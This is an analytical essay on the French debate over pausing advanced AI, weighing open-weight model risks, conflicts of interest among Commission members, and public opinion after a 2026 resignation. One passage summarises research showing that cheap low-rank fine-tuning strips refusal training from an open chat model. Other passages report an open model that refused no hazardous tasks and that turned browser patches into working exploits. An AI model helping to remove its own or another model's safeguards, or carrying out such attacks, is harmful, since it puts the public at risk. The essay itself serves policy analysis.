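Fournes's argument from expert disagreement doesn't by itself justify a pause. A useful comparison is the precautionary principle in France's Environment Charter, which has been part of the constitution since 2005. When environmental damage could be serious and irreversible but is scientifically uncertain, the authorities must assess the risk and adopt provisional, proportionate measures. The Charter doesn't cover AI, but it distinguishes assessing a risk from acting on it, which campaigners often fail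 to do. Fournes's argument supports an assessment, but whether an international halt is proportionate depends on how large the risk is and how much of it a halt would remove.

The value of a pause depends on the size of the risk. As a rough illustration, if a pause removed a tenth of the extinction risk in a world of eight billion people, it would save eight million lives on average at a risk of 1%. At a risk of one in a million, about the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in a century, it would save 800, and a short delay to a few good medicines could cause more deaths than that. The assumed tenth is as uncertain as the risk estimates. LeCun thinks a pause would leave researchers studying the wrong kind of system, so he would put the share near zero, and a halt that only the more careful companies observed might even raise the risk. Fournes answers that the halt must be international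 and verified, and the case for it depends heavily on whether governments could achieve that.

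## Open models, conflicts of interest and how the French debate was framed

### What openness adds to the risk

Open models would make an international halt harder to verify, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre but can't find every hard drive that holds a downloaded copy. But the AI Commission concluded in its 2024 report that openness posed "pas de risque supplémentaire significatif" ("no significant additional risk").

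The word "additional" matters because someone who wants to make a poison can already use a library, a search engine or a closed chatbot. The question is how much more an open model would help them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which appeared within weeks of the Commission's report, applied this test to research on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. It found that most of the research hadn't measured what open models add to existing means, and concluded that the evidence was too thin to say how large the extra risk was. The Commission's finding is stronger, and it's hard to see what evidence could have supported it at the time.

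LeCun supports open models mainly because he expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants one day, and he doesn't want a handful of Californian companies to decide what those assistants say. In October 2023 he warned the physicist Max Tegmark on X that if campaigns about extinction succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, Mensch compared models to programming languages and said that lawmakers should regulate the products people build with them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) lists adaptability and easier collaboration as practical advantages of open models.

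Both men also think that outside scrutiny makes software safer. LeCun often points to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. The comparison is only partly right, because a programmer can read Linux's code and find the faulty line, while even specialists can barely interpret a model's parameters. Still, safety researchers outside the big companies need open models to study a model's internals, and their work also benefits Fournes's side.

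The counter-report gives three replies: nobody can undo a release, users can remove the safeguards, and a finding about today's models is weak evidence about later ones. The first is true. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish had demonstrated the second in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), five months before the Commission reported. They left the parameters of Meta's model unchanged and trained a small correction to add to them. Suppose one block of the model is a table of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, about 67 million in all. The correction can be the product of two thin tables, 8,192 by 8 and 8 by 8,192, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, so training it takes little computation. With one graphics processor and less than $200, they cut the model's refusal rate for harmful requests to about 1%.

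That experiment shows that safeguards on an open model are close to optional. It doesn't show that the 2023 model could do much harm without them, and the Commission may well have been right on this point. The third reply therefore matters most. Mark Zuckerberg, then LeCun's employer, conceded much of it in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

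### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The lag is the time open models took to match the closed models' scores.

That figure may flatter open models somewhat. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't have used in training. The gap also looks slightly longer in cybersecurity, where it probably matters most for now. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for two leading Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

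The short gap gives LeCun's position some support. No American company has kept a capability to itself for long, and rules that kept the strongest models in a few hands would add only months of safety while greatly concentrating power. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, draws a similar conclusion from a warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He thinks the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users, so organisations should prepare their defences. However, the competition LeCun wanted has come mostly from China, which does little for the French independence the Commission hoped to build.

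In Fournes's view, a short gap between closed and open models means that whatever a closed laboratory builds this winter will be openly available and impossible to recall by next summer, probably without safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model. The model was only a few months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, and it refused none of the hazardous tasks that SaferAI set.

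A few months may also be too short for defenders. When developers fix a security hole in a browser, they often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and anyone who reads the correction can work out where the hole was. A report from 29 October 2026 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM 5.3, a newer version of the same model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed a single click from the victim. That price makes "no significant additional risk" very hard to defend as a description of 2026, though a skeptic might still deny that the risk is new in kind, because an expert could have done this before.

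None of this is close to extinction. Browser attacks are crimes that people recover from, and an open model can't take control of humanity if no closed model can. But the lag does limit what a pause could achieve. A treaty could stop new training runs on the largest clusters, which are fairly easy to find, but it couldn't stop someone from retraining a released model on one processor. If a pause is worth having, it has to start before the dangerous model exists and bind the Chinese developers of the best open models.

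### Who gains from which view

Pause IA doesn't think the Commission based its view of risk on evidence alone. The counter-report's pages on conflicts of interest discuss four of the Commission's fifteen members: LeCun, Mensch, Cédric O and Joëlle Barral. Their positions were public. Meta, LeCun's employer, gave its models away, and Mensch's start-up depended on light regulation of such models. Barral was a research director at Google DeepMind.

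O's case is the most awkward. He was France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, then became an adviser to Mistral and one of its first shareholders. The business magazine Capital reported in December 2023 that he had paid under €200 for shares by then worth around €23 million. That June, he had also helped launch an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the draft AI Act would harm Europe's competitiveness. In the autumn, while the Commission was at work, the French government fought binding rules for general-purpose models, as Mistral wanted. O has maintained that he kept to the conditions the public ethics authority set when he left office. Even if he broke no rules, someone with millions at stake in light regulation can still be a poor choice to advise on it.

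In the Commission's defence, a body that advises on AI needs people who build it, and in France most of those people work for companies. Its members also included academics and a trade unionist. The four members' interests weren't identical, since Meta gained from openness whereas Google kept its best models closed. But they shared an interest in avoiding a halt, the recommendation Pause IA most wanted the Commission to consider.

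LeCun makes the opposite charge. In the same exchange with Tegmark, he accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of trying to capture the regulators. The mechanism is plausible, because a licensing system with expensive safety tests would cost a large company little relative to its revenue but could shut out a small rival or a university that wants to release an open model. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. LeCun repeated the accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model in an attack. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he told an American senator who had called for urgent regulation.

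The journalist Noyon (2026), in *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, reports that the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, similarly suspects that claims of imminent general intelligence keep investment flowing. He adds that one could read Amodei's increasingly urgent warnings as nervousness before a stock market listing.

A conflict of interest should change how much weight a person's word carries. As a rough illustration, suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If a neutral expert would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, the expert's warning raises the reader's estimate to 50%. A company head who profits from alarm might also warn 90% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it weren't, so that warning raises the estimate only to about 14%. Reassurance from someone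 who profits when people are not alarmed should be discounted in the same way.

The conflict-of-interest objection doesn't apply to an argument that anyone can check. Russell's point about the robot and its off switch is equally good or bad whoever makes it, and so is LeCun's arithmetic about compounding errors. Some of the people in this dispute have also spoken against their interests. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. LeCun published his view of domination in 2019, long before Mistral existed or anyone was proposing a pause, though he already worked for Facebook.

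LeCun's charge also fits Fournes badly, because Fournes wants to stop the companies that LeCun accuses of profiting from fear. A pause would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than anyone. LeCun would reply that sincere campaigners can still serve someone else's purpose, and he told Tegmark that Hinton and Bengio were giving "ammunition" to the lobbyists. Economists call this pattern "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and smugglers who both supported bans on selling alcohol. It's a fair warning about weak rules that incumbents might help to write, but it has much less force against a halt that would cover the incumbents too.

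Both men have newer potential conflicts of interest. Fournes leads an organisation whose donors give because they fear AI. LeCun no longer works for Meta, but his new company is a bet that LLMs are a dead end, and a general pause would presumably stop its work too.

### The Commission's choice of words

Fournes also objects to the Commission's language, which he thinks prejudges whether AI is dangerous. In its report, the Commission set out to "dédiaboliser l'IA" (stop people demonising AI), described AI as a tool, compared it with electricity, and called the darker possibilities "scénarios d'épouvante" (horror scenarios).

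The verb implies that the fear is an image problem. That would be a reasonable opening if the chapter then showed why the fear was mistaken, but the Commission's evidence was mostly about jobs and growth. The Commission also warned against too much optimism.

In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion, the Commission's co-chair, and Simon Bunel used the electricity comparison to forecast productivity growth. They estimated that AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year for a decade if it follows the pattern of electricity in the 1920s, or 0.8 points if it follows that of computers in the late 1990s. After ten years, output per worker would be roughly 14% or 8% higher than it would otherwise have been. This is a sensible method for an economist studying how quickly factories and offices adopt a new technology.

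The comparison with electricity doesn't help us judge whether AI can be controlled, because electricity can't plan a way around a fuse. The word "tool" has the same limitation, and has become even less apt over time. In March 2024 most people used AI by typing a question and reading the answer, which is much like using a tool. An agent that receives a goal and chooses its own steps is different, as the Hugging Face hack showed, even if one accepts LeCun's view that its operators were to blame.

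### Whether extinction talk is a distraction

French critics on the left often dislike both camps. They think talk of extinction, like talk of limitless abundance, distracts from what AI companies are doing now. Noyon, who writes the climate newsletter 420ppm and counts himself among the skeptics, lists the neglected subjects as a financial bubble, the deskilling of work, the growing concentration of wealth, pollution from data centres, and the arms industry's use of AI.

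*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether one worry crowds out another. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about present harms or about benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, disinformation or lost jobs, which concerned them more throughout. This is fairly good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion. The critics could still be right that existential risk draws away ministers' time and campaign donations, which are more limited than a reader's capacity for worry.

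This criticism doesn't fit the counter-report well, since the report also covers unemployment and social media recommendation algorithms. Pause IA and the critics could agree on much of that, though the critics would not put a treaty on superintelligence first.

In September 2026, a week after Coxon resigned, Noyon was joking with colleagues about the end of the world when he began to wonder whether his own side was short-sighted to dismiss the warnings. He thought of the climate debate, in which many geologists were slow to accept that people could change the atmosphere, partly because of links with the fossil fuel industry, but also because they had been trained to think in terms of long cycles and vast natural forces. He wondered whether his amusement at developers who say they are creating "god in a box" was a similar mistake.

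He remained unconvinced. His main objection is that the worried camp keeps switching between two claims. Its examples, such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses, are existing threats that AI makes worse, but its conclusion is that a sentient superintelligence will choose to sweep humanity aside. He compares the first picture to polytheism, with many gods taking sides in human quarrels, and the second to monotheism. He also mocks a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, in which an American president changes course in 2029 and agrees with China to slow down. Under the plan, each country builds new data centres within range of the other's missiles, the Chinese in Canada and the Americans in Mongolia, so that each could destroy the other's centres if the other cheated.

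Noyon is right about the slide, and campaigners should say which claim their evidence supports. But his two categories leave out the case that worries Hinton and Russell most, in which a system without malice or consciousness causes harm nobody asked for while pursuing a task. The rogue agents of 2026 are examples of this case. His mockery of the missile plan is harder to answer, because advocates of a pause need a believable account of why two rival governments would agree to one and keep to it.

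### After Coxon's resignation

Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and within days French writers were discussing a slowdown as a practical proposal. Noyon wrote on 15 September that talk of an AI apocalypse and a coordinated pause had been everywhere. That same autumn, Libération interviewed Michael Jordan and asked him about the alarm, and Clubic announced the November march. Skeptics still got plenty of space, but they now had to respond to people inside the industry as well as to activists.

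The coverage also spread mistakes. Levy (2026), in *IA avancée*, reports that a PauseAI coordinator protesting at the European Parliament on 21 September attributed to Anthropic an estimate that the risk of extinction exceeds 10%. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, it was the personal estimate of Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. The campaign accuses the Commission of confusing two open letters, so it should be more careful itself.

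Levy reports that 62.3% of 2,094 French adults surveyed online between 13 and 15 September thought advanced AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and only 6.3% ruled the danger out. About 48% wanted to suspend development of the most advanced models, while 33% wanted to continue. Support for a pause was highest among left-wing voters, at 56%, but was also close to half among supporters of Macron's alliance and of the far-right National Rally.

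Those numbers are less reliable than they look. The interviews began five days after a widely reported resignation, so they may have caught a temporary peak in concern. "Moderate" has no fixed meaning, and 12.2% chose the option that extinction was almost certain, far more than one would expect from people who had thought hard about it. Support was also weaker when the question mentioned a trade-off. When asked whether they would let France fall behind for the sake of safer AI, 42.6% said they would and 40.2% said they would not, a difference well within the survey's margin of error.

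Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group that favours new technology, sees an ordinary technology panic that will fade as people gain experience of AI. The youngest respondents, aged 18 to 24, don't fit this explanation. Fewer than 5% of them never use AI, yet 55% of the age group wanted a pause, more than in any other. A quarter of all respondents shared LeCun's suspicion of company heads and thought the warnings from inside the laboratories were a marketing ploy, while about half thought they were sincere.

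The French government's tone had changed by November. Macron was speaking of "real risks to our collective security", two and a half years after his Commission set out to stop people demonising AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 9 November he hosted the meeting that agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed it. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, and Macron said there were also commitments to share warnings about serious incidents.

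Mensch's company, Mistral, signed a safety declaration alongside the American firms whose dominance open models were supposed to prevent. That doesn't mean he now believes in extinction risk, since a company can want a way to shut down a faulty agent without thinking it will take over the world. The promise is also weaker for an open model, because Mistral can switch off the copies on its own servers but not those that other people have downloaded.

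The Call set no common limit on how much risk is acceptable. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, said it was too weak. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not join, although the American Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Pause IA had called a march for five days later to demand a treaty.
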